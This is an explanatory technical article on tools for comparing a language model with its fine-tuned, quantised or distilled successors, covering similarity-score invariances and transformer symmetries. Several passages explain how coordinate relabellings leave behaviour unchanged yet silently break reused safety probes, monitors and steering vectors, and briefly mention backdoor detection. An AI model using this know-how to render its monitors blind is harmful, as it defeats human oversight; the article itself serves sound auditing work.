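# What tools for comparing a model with its successor ignore, and how that changes safety conclusions

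## What is compared, and what it means to ignore a difference

Developers save versions of a language model during training, adapt the finished model to a task, compress it for cheaper hardware, or train a smaller model to imitate it. Each of these steps produces a successor to the earlier model. Safety work on the earlier model, such as a detector for harmful requests or a study of its internal concepts, is expensive to repeat. Developers and auditors therefore compare the successor with the earlier model to check whether the old findings still hold.

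Every comparison tool ignores some differences between models, and different tools ignore different ones, so whether two models count as the same depends partly on the tool. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey more than 50 measures and warn that two of them can give materially different results for the same pair of models.

### Models, successors and the tools that read them

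A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. The model's weights are the strengths of the connections between layers, and training adjusts them. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. They form a vector, with one coordinate for each number.

Most current language models are transformers, whose layers share a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output f(x) from the stream x and adds it back, so the stream becomes x + f(x). Layers take their input and add their output through linear maps, so a single coordinate of the stream should in theory have no special meaning, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). In practice, training favours some coordinates over others.

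One way to produce a successor is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a general-purpose model trained further on radiological images. A fine-tuned model's weights tend to stay very close to the original model's, according to earlier work cited in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025).

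A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during a training run. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) saved a checkpoint every 1,000 iterations while training a small open model. Two checkpoints from the same run differ only by the training between them.

Quantisation stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, at lower numerical precision, which saves memory and time. The Apertus team tested versions with weights of two to six bits instead of the original sixteen.

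Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, Panferov and colleagues recorded an 8-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities for the 256 most likely next tokens, then trained smaller students mainly to match those probabilities. The teacher has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, and the largest student has 24 layers with 3,072 each, so neither their layers nor their coordinates correspond one to one.

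A linear probe is a classifier applied to a model's activations. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation vector by a fixed number, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A developer trains it on labelled examples of some property, such as harmfulness, and can then leave it running as a monitor.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and has a direction and a strength on each input. Researchers try to work out what concept each latent stands for. A crosscoder extends this method to two models, which share one set of latents, but each latent has a separate direction in each model. For example, the crosscoder in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) has 30,720 latents for a model with 960 coordinates per layer.

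### Two matrices and a triangle

Most comparisons start by running the same n inputs through both models and recording the activations of one chosen layer in each, with one row per input. This gives a matrix X for the original and a matrix Y for the successor. Each row of X corresponds to the same input as that row of Y, but the columns need not correspond. For example, the fifth coordinate of the chosen layer may do a different job in each model.

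A similarity score is a function s(X, Y) that returns a number. It is invariant to a set of transformations if

s(X, Y) = s(XA, YB) for every A and B in the set,

which is the form that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues use in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Multiplying X by the matrix A changes the coordinates in which the first model's activations appear, and B does the same for the second model. If no permitted A and B can move the score, then the score ignores those changes.

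Three prompts and a layer with only two coordinates are enough to draw this.

| Prompt | Original | Turned by 90° | Second coordinate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| B | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 2) |
| C | (0, −2) | (2, 0) | (0, −4) |

When plotted, the original activations form a triangle. Suppose the successor's activations form the same triangle rotated by 90 degrees. A tool that subtracts the two matrices entry by entry finds a distance of about 5.3, which is more than the distance of 3.7 between the original and a layer that outputs only zeros. A tool that measures the sides of each triangle finds 4, 3.6 and 3.6 for both, so it reports no change.

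The right tool depends on what else in the system uses these numbers. If the successor's next layer has weights that undo the turn, the model behaves exactly as before and the turn is harmless. But if a monitor from the old model is still attached and raises an alarm when the first coordinate exceeds 1, it now fires on prompt C instead of prompt A.

### From strictest to loosest

The transformations that tools ignore can mostly be ordered from strictest to loosest. Each kind in the table includes all the kinds above it, so a tool that ignores one kind also ignores all the stricter ones.

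| What the tool ignores | What may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Every number |
| Signed permutation | The order of the coordinates, and the sign of any of them | The set of coordinates, up to sign |
| Rotation (reflections included) | The axes, as long as they stay at right angles | All lengths, angles and distances |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | The axes and the overall size | Angles, and ratios of distances |
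| Invertible linear map | Any direction may stretch or shrink | What a newly fitted linear readout can compute |

The quarter turn above is a signed permutation because it swaps the two coordinates and flips one sign. A 45-degree turn would mix the coordinates, so it would count only as a rotation. Doubling the second coordinate belongs at the bottom of the table, and it changes which prompts lie close together. A's nearest neighbour is C before the stretch and B after it.

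The jump to the last row is larger than it looks. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a tool that ignores both rotations and stretches of single coordinates must ignore every invertible linear map, because each such map consists of a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation.

A looser comparison is not always better. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings in which an axis runs between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". A comparison that ignores rotations discards the meaning of those axes. The order from strict to loose is also incomplete. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes families of functionally equivalent representations that cannot be rotated into one another.

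A mean shift adds the same vector to the activations of every input. It falls outside this order because no rotation or stretch about the origin can reproduce it, so a tool's place in the table does not determine whether the tool ignores shifts. In the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, plain Procrustes distance ignores rotations but detects shifts, while the soft matching distance ignores shifts but detects rotations. This matters for successors because fine-tuning can move all activations in one direction, and a tool that ignores mean shifts will miss this change.

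Sparse recoding does not fit either, for a different reason. It leaves the activations unchanged and replaces one sparse dictionary with another that describes them about equally well, so there is no matrix A to write down. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can produce different lists of concepts, and earlier work cited by Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, suggests that neither need be the unique or complete list. A latent that appears only in the successor's dictionary may therefore reflect a change in the model or only a change of dictionary.

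### How a difference drops out

Sometimes the formula itself removes the difference. Many scores compute how similar each input is to every other input within each model, then compare the resulting n-by-n tables rather than the coordinates. The table for X is XXᵀ. If Q is a rotation, then QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The rotation is therefore removed before the two models are compared.

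Preprocessing is easier to overlook. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) subtract the mean from the activations and divide by their overall size before computing any distance, which they describe as standard practice. These steps remove mean shifts and uniform scaling, whichever distance is used. Two papers that preprocess activations differently can therefore both report a "Procrustes distance" while ignoring different things.

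Preprocessing can also remove an invariance. Rescaling each coordinate to the same spread makes a tool ignore stretching along individual coordinates. But the spreads depend on the choice of axes, so a tool that ignored rotations before the rescaling was added no longer does.

The remaining way is to fit a map first and compare afterwards. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) expresses this as the minimum of ‖X − YT‖ over all maps T in a chosen set, where X and Y are the two sets of activations. The choice of set determines what the tool ignores. If T ranges over permutations, the tool finds the best one-to-one matching of coordinates. If T ranges over rotations, the tool performs Procrustes alignment, which rotates one set of activations as close as possible to the other. The paper also combines fitting with preprocessing by applying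 an adjustable amount of whitening, which evens out the spread in all directions, before the search over rotations. At full whitening, the metric ignores every invertible linear map.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) argues that similarity is always relative to the family of predictors allowed to map one representation to the other. Two representations can appear distinct under a rigid predictor and identical under a more flexible one. The direction of the map also matters, because if a student has discarded information, a map from teacher to student may fit perfectly while the reverse map fails. The paper therefore requires a good fit in both directions before two representations count as equivalent.

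The differences a probe ignores depend on whether it is retrained on the successor. Retraining fits a new map, which adapts to any invertible change of coordinates, whereas reusing the old probe with its weights fixed allows no adaptation.

### Ignoring too little and ignoring too much

Ding and colleagues borrow two terms from statistical testing. A good measure has specificity, meaning that it ignores changes that do not matter, and sensitivity, meaning that it responds to changes that do.

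A tool that ignores too little reports harmless changes of coordinates as changes in the model. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) demonstrates this with a small trained image classifier. Cain inserted an invertible linear map into the classifier and put its inverse into the next layer, which left every prediction the same. But the cosine similarity between pairs of activation vectors (a measure of the angle between them) changed by 0.13 on average, and the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after was only 0.72, where 1 would mean identical lists.

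These were small networks and a deliberate intervention, but the same error can affect decisions about language models. Karasan rotated the hidden coordinates of five language models without changing the functions they compute. He then counted the significant dimensions of their activations using a common procedure that compares the activations with a copy whose columns have been shuffled. Shuffling preserves the distribution of values in each coordinate, which depends on the choice of axes. Rotation changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. The pipeline under study uses these counts to decide whether a retrieved text contains the evidence for an answer, and the median rate of flipped decisions was 26%. No decisions flipped when he repeated the procedure with new random seeds and no rotation.

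Such rotations also occur outside experiments. QuaRot, a quantisation method that Karasan cites, inserts rotations into the residual stream and absorbs them into the neighbouring weights. Comparing the rotated weights with the originals entry by entry would show a large change even before any rounding.

A tool that ignores too much misses changes that matter. The clearest example is model outputs, where each column has a fixed meaning. Klabunde and colleagues observe that a measure that ignores permutations of these columns would treat two models as equivalent even if they put all their probability on different classes. Such a measure would not distinguish a filter that passes every prompt from one that blocks every prompt.

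The problem is less obvious when comparing activations. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score which ignores all invertible linear maps cannot tell two representations apart if the layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs and the activations of different inputs are linearly independent. Under these conditions, some invertible linear map carries one set of activations onto the other. For example, given linearly independent activations for 1,000 prompts in a layer of 4,096 coordinates, such a score could not distinguish a faithful successor from an unrelated model of the same width.

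A similarity score can miss differences that its formal invariances do not cover. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score from 0 to 1, ignores rotation, uniform scaling and mean shift, but its invariances do not include the deletion of information. Ding and colleagues removed the principal components of a layer of the language model BERT (the directions in which its activations vary), starting with the smallest. They compared the resulting CKA distance from the original layer with the CKA distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. The first distance exceeded the second only after 97% of the components were gone, when the accuracy of a probe for sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, with 50% being chance. A weighted variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which in its basic form ignores every invertible linear map, detected the deletions much sooner.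 But it also placed the seventh layers of the two BERT models further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network.

How much a comparison should ignore depends on the task, and four tasks make up most of the practical work. Someone comparing checkpoints wants to know when a model changed during training, which is easier to find because all checkpoints of a run start from the same coordinates. Someone auditing a fine-tune wants to know what the extra training added or removed. That change is often small, so the main risk is a tool that ignores too much. When a developer reuses a safety probe after an update, the probe's old weights determine what counts as a change, and even a harmless rotation can stop it from working. A distilled student usually has a different width from its teacher, so the strictest comparison is impossible and the analyst must choose what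 to ignore before comparing them.

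## Which changes of coordinates leave a transformer's behaviour unchanged

One possible rule for comparing a model with its successor is to ignore every change of coordinates that leaves the output the same for every input. These changes are called function-preserving transformations, and the architecture determines which ones exist. The rule is attractive because it seems to require no judgement about what the comparison is for.

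All the transformations below rest on the same algebra. If one linear map feeds directly into another, applying an invertible matrix A after the first and its inverse before the second changes the intermediate values but not the output. In a transformer, an operation such as an activation function or a normalisation step usually sits between the maps, which limits the choices of A that still cancel.

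### Neurons in the MLP

Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, a small feed-forward network that computes

W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

W₁ and the bias b₁ turn the input x into a list of hidden neuron values, the activation function φ acts on each value separately, and W₂ combines the results. Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the output the same, because φ treats all neurons alike and Pᵀ restores the old order. This works for any activation function applied in this way.

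Rescaling a neuron leaves the model's behaviour unchanged only if the neuron's activation function φ satisfies φ(cz) = cφ(z), where c is the scaling factor. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, satisfies this for every positive c, so doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the model's output. GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2, doesn't satisfy it: GELU(2) is about 1.95, but twice GELU(1) is about 1.68. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) therefore excludes GELU layers from its list of exact rescalings.

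Llama and Qwen models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes Swish(g) × u. Only g passes through the activation function, so multiplying the weights that produce u by any non-zero c and the neuron's outgoing weights by 1/c leaves the output unchanged. Since c can be negative, a gated neuron can change sign as well as position and size.

### Attention heads

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It scores pairs of tokens by multiplying queries with keys, uses the scores to take a weighted sum of the values, and writes the result to the residual stream through an output matrix. The score for two tokens with inputs x and y is

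(W_Q x)·(W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y.

Replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K leaves every attention score the same, for any invertible A. The values can also be multiplied by a second invertible matrix if the output matrix absorbs its inverse, because the weighted sum between them is linear. The heads can be reordered too, because the layer adds their outputs. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes each head by the product of its query and key matrices and the product of its value and output matrices, which none of these changes affect.

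Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which many current models use, removes most of the freedom on the query–key side. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The score then contains an extra rotation R(τ) that depends on the distance τ between the tokens:

xᵀ W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K y.

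A change of coordinates must now leave the score the same at every distance. At distance zero R is the identity, so if the queries are multiplied by A, the keys must still be multiplied by (Aᵀ)⁻¹. At other distances Aᵀ must also commute with R(τ), so that the order in which they are applied makes no difference. Because the pairs rotate at different speeds, A cannot mix them. Within a pair it can rotate and scale, but it cannot reflect, because a reflection reverses the direction of rotation. For a head with 128 coordinates, A therefore has 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives the full derivation.

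RoPE does not act on the values, so any invertible map is still allowed there. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that these two kinds of map, together with reordering the heads, are all the symmetries of attention with RoPE. Many models also let several query heads share one key head and one value head. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that all heads in such a group must use the same maps.

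### The residual stream

The residual stream for one token can be written as a row vector h, which a rotation G turns into hG at every layer. A layer that reads from the stream originally computes hWᵀ. Changing its weights from W to WG cancels the rotation, because hG(WG)ᵀ = hGGᵀWᵀ = hWᵀ. A layer that writes to the stream must multiply its output by G. The embedding table counts as the first layer that writes to the stream, and the final output matrix as the last that reads from it. The same G must apply at every depth because each layer adds its output to what is already in the stream.

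The remaining obstacle is normalisation. Most recent open models use RMSNorm, which divides h by its root mean square, written RMS(h), and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain γᵢ:

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ hᵢ / RMS(h).

A rotation preserves lengths, so RMS(h) stays the same. The gains are the problem, because each one multiplies a particular coordinate. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, h = (1, 7), with gains of 2 and 1. The root mean square of h is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5.

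| | Stream | Divided by 5 | After the gains | Needed for the same function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, gains (2, 1) | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | (0.4, 1.4) | (0.4, 1.4) |
| Turned by 90°, gains swapped to (1, 2) | (−7, 1) | (−1.4, 0.2) | (−1.4, 0.4) | (−1.4, 0.4) |
| Turned by 45°, gains (2, 1) | (−4.24, 5.66) | (−0.85, 1.13) | (−1.70, 1.13) | (−0.71, 1.27) |

The last column is the original result rotated by the same angle. The 90-degree rotation is a signed permutation, and it gives the result in that column once the gains swap places. The gains keep their signs because the activation already includes the minus sign.

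The 45-degree rotation does not preserve the model's behaviour, and no other pair of gains can fix this, because different inputs would need different gains. This input would need gains of 0.83 and 1.13, whereas the input (7, 1) would need 2.17 and 1.88. In the rotated coordinates, the gain step becomes the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). The entries of 0.5 mix the two coordinates, which separate gains cannot do. If the original gains were equal, those entries would be zero and any rotation would preserve the behaviour.

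Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves the general result that if the gains distinguish every pair of coordinates, signed permutations are the only rotations that leave an RMSNorm transformer's behaviour unchanged while its gains stay separate. Two coordinates can share a gain in one layer and still meet this condition, as long as their gains differ in another. Sweeney checked five public models and found up to 345 coordinates with the same gain in a single layer, but no pair that matched in every layer.

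LayerNorm, an older method used in GPT-2 and BERT, subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling. Reordering the coordinates doesn't change their average, but flipping only some of their signs does. For example, LayerNorm without gains turns (1, 7) into (−1, 1). If flipping the sign of the first coordinate were allowed, (−1, 7) would become (1, 1), but LayerNorm turns it into (−1, 1) again. Flipping every sign works if the offset LayerNorm adds at the end also changes sign, so LayerNorm models allow any reordering of the coordinates, with or without flipping every sign.

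Once the gains are moved into the neighbouring weights, any rotation of the stream can again be matched by rotating the weights, leaving the model's behaviour unchanged. Suppose the next layer in the example adds the two normalised coordinates. Its weights are (1, 1), and it outputs 0.4 + 1.4 = 1.8. Changing its weights to (2, 1) and setting both gains to 1 gives the same result, 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.4 = 1.8. A 45-degree rotation then changes the normalised stream to (−0.85, 1.13) and the weights to (0.71, 2.12), and their dot product is still 1.8. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses this step to align large models. LayerNorm also requires moving the subtraction of the average into the layers that write to the stream.

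Two files that compute the same function can therefore allow different changes of coordinates, depending on how they store the weights. This also explains why van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, derives a continuous family of rotations for LayerNorm transformers, while Sweeney finds only permutations and a sign. Van Nierop's algebra leaves out LayerNorm's learned scale and offset, so it describes a model that has already absorbed them into its other weights.

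RMSNorm also cancels any uniform scaling of the stream, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. It does not cancel stretching of single coordinates, which changes RMS(h) by a different factor for each input, so no fixed change of weights can compensate. The same is true of a mean shift. LayerNorm cancels one kind of shift, adding the same number to every coordinate, because it subtracts the average.

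Which recorded activations a transformation alters depends on where it acts.

| Transformation | Activations that change | Activations that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering or rescaling MLP neurons | MLP neurons | Attention, residual stream |
| Map between queries and keys | Queries and keys | Attention weights, head outputs, residual stream |
| Map between values and output matrix | Values | Attention weights, head outputs, residual stream |
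| Signed permutation of the residual stream | Residual stream, and everything layers write to it | Queries, keys, values, attention weights, MLP neurons |

An analyst who compares attention weights needs to match the heads but not the coordinates inside them. Comparing value vectors number by number is unreliable unless something guarantees that both models use the same coordinates.

### Relabelling real models

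Sweeney applied random allowed relabellings to seven models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and compared their logits (the raw scores behind a model's predictions) before and after. The largest difference was 0.000128, which is consistent with rounding error. Flipping signs independently is not allowed in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, and doing so changed the logits by up to 105.8.

The next test used LoRA adapters, small sets of weight changes that developers train for one task and store separately from the model. Sweeney trained adapters to classify film reviews by sentiment, relabelled the underlying model with a random signed permutation, and tried to attach the adapters to the relabelled model.

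| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with adapter | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Relabelled model without adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Adapter copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Adapter reordered, signs left out | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Adapter reordered, with signs | 0.944 | 0.950 |

On the Qwen model, an adapter with every coordinate in the right place but half the signs wrong gave no benefit. A wrong sign turns a weight change δ into −δ, an error of 2δ. If half the signs are wrong, the expected squared error is twice the adapter's squared size, whereas removing the adapter would give a squared error equal to its squared size. On TinyLlama, an adapter with the same mistake kept about a quarter of its benefit, so the error formula does not predict accuracy exactly.

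Alignment software can also overlook sign flips. Git Re-Basin, a standard method, searches only over permutations, which suits LayerNorm models. On three relabelled RMSNorm models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Sweeney found that matching coordinates by correlation recovered about half of them, because a coordinate whose sign has flipped correlates negatively with its true partner. Matching by the absolute value of the correlation, then reading off the sign, recovered all of them.

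Lists of important coordinates are equally fragile. Sweeney computed steering vectors for TinyLlama, which are directions that researchers add to the residual stream to make a model, for example, refuse more or flatter less. After the coordinates were relabelled, the vectors had the same effect to within 0.00003 as long as the sign changes were applied to them too, but their ten largest coordinates had almost no overlap with the original ten. A published list of "refusal coordinates" therefore applies only to the weights file it came from.

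### When an unchanged function is not enough

Cain's experiments seem to support the rule of ignoring changes that leave the function unchanged. He also inserted invertible maps into a second image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs. As with the first classifier, every prediction stayed the same, while the cosine similarity between pairs of images changed by 0.05 on average and the nearest-neighbour overlap fell to 0.72.

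The effect on the cosines depended on how unevenly the map stretched the space. A pure rotation did not change them. When the largest stretch was 20 times the smallest, 37% of images had a different nearest neighbour. Cain concludes that analysts should either use quantities that no invertible map can change or state which coordinates they have chosen.

That conclusion is too broad for the residual stream. Cain placed his maps directly before a linear classifier, where nothing restricts them, and he names residual connections and normalisation as open questions. In the residual stream, RMSNorm allows only rotations and uniform scaling, both of which preserve cosine similarity. The uneven stretches that distorted Cain's cosines would change a transformer's outputs if applied there. A score such as basic CCA, which ignores every invertible linear map, would therefore miss changes in the residual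 stream that alter behaviour.

Cosine similarity is less reliable just after the normalisation step. In the two-coordinate example, the inputs (1, 7) and (7, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.28 before the gains are applied and 0.34 after. Someone who records activations at this point in a model and in a copy whose gains have been folded into its weights will measure different cosine similarities, even though the two behave identically.

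A change of coordinates can alter a gradient-based ranking of attention heads without altering the model's behaviour. A gradient measures how much a model's error would change if each weight changed slightly, and some compression methods remove the attention heads with the smallest gradients. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and its key weights by 1/c doesn't change the model's outputs, but it divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that, if none of these gradients is zero, choosing c separately for each head can produce any ranking of the heads.

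In 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, Kim compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after rescaling. Typically, only one head was in both sets. Kim also took two versions of a sentiment classifier that made identical predictions and removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from each. The two lists of removed heads differed in four heads, and the resulting models had accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%.

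Kim chose these rescalings deliberately. Training left only a small imbalance between the paired weights in eight public models, where the factors needed to balance them lay between 0.84 and 1.08. But even the mildest rescalings in the study changed which heads the method removed, and on one task they produced an accuracy gap of 18 percentage points.

A claim that a head matters little to what the model computes should not depend on the scaling factor c. One of Kim's remedies is to multiply the size of each gradient by the size of the corresponding weights, so that c cancels. Another is to remove each head in turn and measure the effect directly. Gradients with respect to the input need no correction, because they depend only on the function the model computes. A corrected ranking is not necessarily good, however, and Kim notes that pruning by one can still harm accuracy.

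If the question is how a model will respond to further training, the dependence on c is real and a comparison should not remove it. For a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the product of the paired weights changes, to first order, by

−η(c²U + c⁻²V),

where U and V are fixed matrices that come from the two gradients. Two copies with identical outputs but different values of c can therefore compute different functions after one identical training step. More elaborate training methods do not remove the problem in general: *Same Function, Different Trajectory* reports that no standard optimiser treats all such copies alike.

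Signed permutations are safer than general rotations if the model will be trained further. AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models, keeps a running record for each weight. Sweeney shows algebraically that a signed permutation moves these records without disturbing them, although he did not resume training to check. A general rotation does disturb them, because the record for a mixture of two coordinates depends on information that AdamW never stored. Rotations can still be useful during training. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) trained language models 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficiently as with AdamW by taking each step in rotated coordinates.

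This matters for safety tests that involve training. If an auditor measures how many fine-tuning steps it takes to remove a model's refusals, the result may not hold for a rescaled or rotated copy, even if the copy answers every prompt identically before fine-tuning.

Quantisation also depends on the choice of coordinates, because it rounds each coordinate separately. Two models that behave identically can therefore have different quantised successors. *GaugeQuant* (2026) searches the rotations of the value vectors that leave the full-precision model's behaviour unchanged, looking for one that reduces rounding error. It does not rotate the queries and keys, because RoPE allows too few rotations there to help.

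Probes, steering vectors and adapters fail for a simpler reason. Like the monitor in the earlier triangle example, they aren't adjusted to compensate when the residual stream changes from h to hG. A probe with weights w computes the same answer only if w also becomes wG. If the signs in G are random and the probe's weight is spread over many coordinates, reordering w without applying the signs is little better than guessing, because the resulting direction is almost perpendicular to the correct one.

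A comparison should ignore a change of coordinates that leaves the model's function unchanged only if everything that will use the activations or weights is changed to match. That includes monitors, adapters, optimisers and rounding schemes as well as the model's own layers.

### What further training does to the coordinates

Ordinary fine-tuning seldom relabels a model's coordinates, although the symmetries allow relabellings that leave behaviour unchanged. Sweeney used activations on ordinary text to match the residual-stream coordinates of public models with those of successors trained from the same base. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, 96.2% of coordinates were matched to the same coordinate in the successor. All of them were between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and between TinyLlama and its further-trained variants.

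Even the missing 3.8% may be an artefact of the matching. In the mathematics comparison, 29 coordinates appeared to have changed sign on one set of texts, but none of these matches held on all four sets that Sweeney tried.

Inheritance was strong enough to identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek trained from the mathematics model, matched that model on every coordinate. It matched the coding model from the same family on 91.5% of coordinates, and Qwen2-1.5B, which comes from a separate pretraining run, on 0.2%.

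A coordinate can keep its position while its values change. For the mathematics model, the typical correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30. The retention figures therefore justify comparing coordinate 17 in one model with coordinate 17 in the other, but they do not show that the two models represent inputs in the same way.

Fitting an alignment where none is needed can do harm. Sweeney trained a sparse autoencoder on the base Qwen model and used it to reconstruct the mathematics model's activations, after aligning the two models in several ways. Guessing the average activation would give an error of 1.

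| Alignment between the models | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.673 |
| Fitted permutation | 0.817 |
| Fitted signed permutation | 0.942 |
| Fitted rotation | 1.115 |
| New autoencoder trained on the mathematics model | 0.329 |

Each additional freedom made the result worse, because the fitted maps picked up peculiarities of the texts used to fit them. The pattern was less clear for other tools. Adapters transferred about equally well under every alignment, and a fitted rotation strengthened a steering vector when it was transferred in one direction but weakened it in the other.

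Relabelling coordinates explains very little of the difference between separately pretrained models. Sweeney compared Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that only 15 of 1,536 coordinates kept the same partner and sign across four sets of texts. The best signed permutation of the whole residual stream predicted the second model's activations worse than their average did. About half the fitted signs in such comparisons are negative, which isn't evidence of real sign flips because Sweeney got the same share after shuffling the data so that the inputs no longer corresponded.

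When a successor is trained from the same base, the coordinates it inherits are a better starting point for comparison than a fitted alignment. The main exception is when software has rewritten the successor's weights. For example, a quantisation tool may fold the normalisation gains into adjacent weights and rotate the residual stream. If the tool records its rotation, an analyst can undo it exactly instead of estimating it from activations.

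## What common similarity scores ignore

If a successor has kept its parent's coordinates, an analyst can compare the two models' activations number by number. Most published comparisons instead use scores designed for networks whose coordinates do not correspond. These scores all ignore rotations, and some ignore other transformations too.

The example has four prompts and a layer with two coordinates. The first coordinate is 1 for English prompts and −1 for French ones. The second is 1 for harmless prompts and −1 for harmful ones. The original model's activations X have the rows (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Y is the successor's activations on the same prompts.

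### From formula to invariance

Cosine similarity in fixed coordinates compares each input's vector in one model with the same input's vector in the other:

cos(xᵢ, yᵢ) = xᵢ·yᵢ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖),

averaged over the inputs. Dividing by the lengths removes uniform scaling, but rotations still count. If the successor rotates the activations by 90 degrees, (1, 1) becomes (−1, 1), and the cosine is 0 for every prompt. Mean shifts count too. Adding 5 to the first coordinate of every row lowers the average cosine from 1 to 0.15. Centring, which subtracts each column's mean, brings it back to 1.

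Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures the distance between every pair of inputs within each model and then correlates the two lists of distances. Researchers often use Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the distances. With Euclidean distances, RSA ignores rotations and mean shifts because neither changes how far apart two points are. Spearman correlation also makes it ignore uniform scaling, which preserves the order of the distances.

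The changes that RSA ignores depend on the distance it uses. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with brain recordings, uses one minus the Pearson correlation across coordinates. This correlation subtracts the average of each input's coordinates. That average depends on the axes, so a rotation can change the score. Flipping the signs of some coordinates can also change the score, even though such flips can leave an RMSNorm model's behavior the same. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses cosine distances, which ignore rotations but not mean shifts.

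Linear CKA, the usual form of CKA, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y are centred and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating Y by Q turns YᵀX into QᵀYᵀX, which has the same size. Multiplying Y by c multiplies the top and the bottom by c². Stretching one coordinate does change the score. If the successor multiplies the first coordinate by 10, YᵀX has 40 and 4 on its diagonal, and CKA is (1,600 + 16) / (5.66 × 400.02) = 0.714.

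Procrustes distance is what remains after the best rotation. Kornblith and colleagues give the solution:

min ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖∗,

where the minimum is over rotations Q and ‖·‖∗ adds up a matrix's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches space along its main axes. Dividing ‖YᵀX‖∗ by ‖X‖ ‖Y‖ gives a similarity between 0 and 1. After the tenfold stretch it is (40 + 4) / (2.83 × 20.10) = 0.774.

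CCA finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the mean of these correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. An invertible linear map changes the weights needed to form each sum but not which sums can be formed, so CCA ignores all such maps and the score is still 1 after the stretch.

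Two variants try to stop unimportant directions from counting as much as important ones. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, first keep only enough principal components to explain 99% of the variance in each model, then apply CCA. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, keep every direction but replace the mean with a weighted one. Their score, PWCCA, is

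Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|,

where hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum found in X and xⱼ is column j of X. The weights come from only one of the models, so swapping the models can change the score. They also add up absolute values column by column, which depends on the axes. PWCCA therefore detects some rotations of the model that supplies the weights, while ignoring every invertible linear map of the other.

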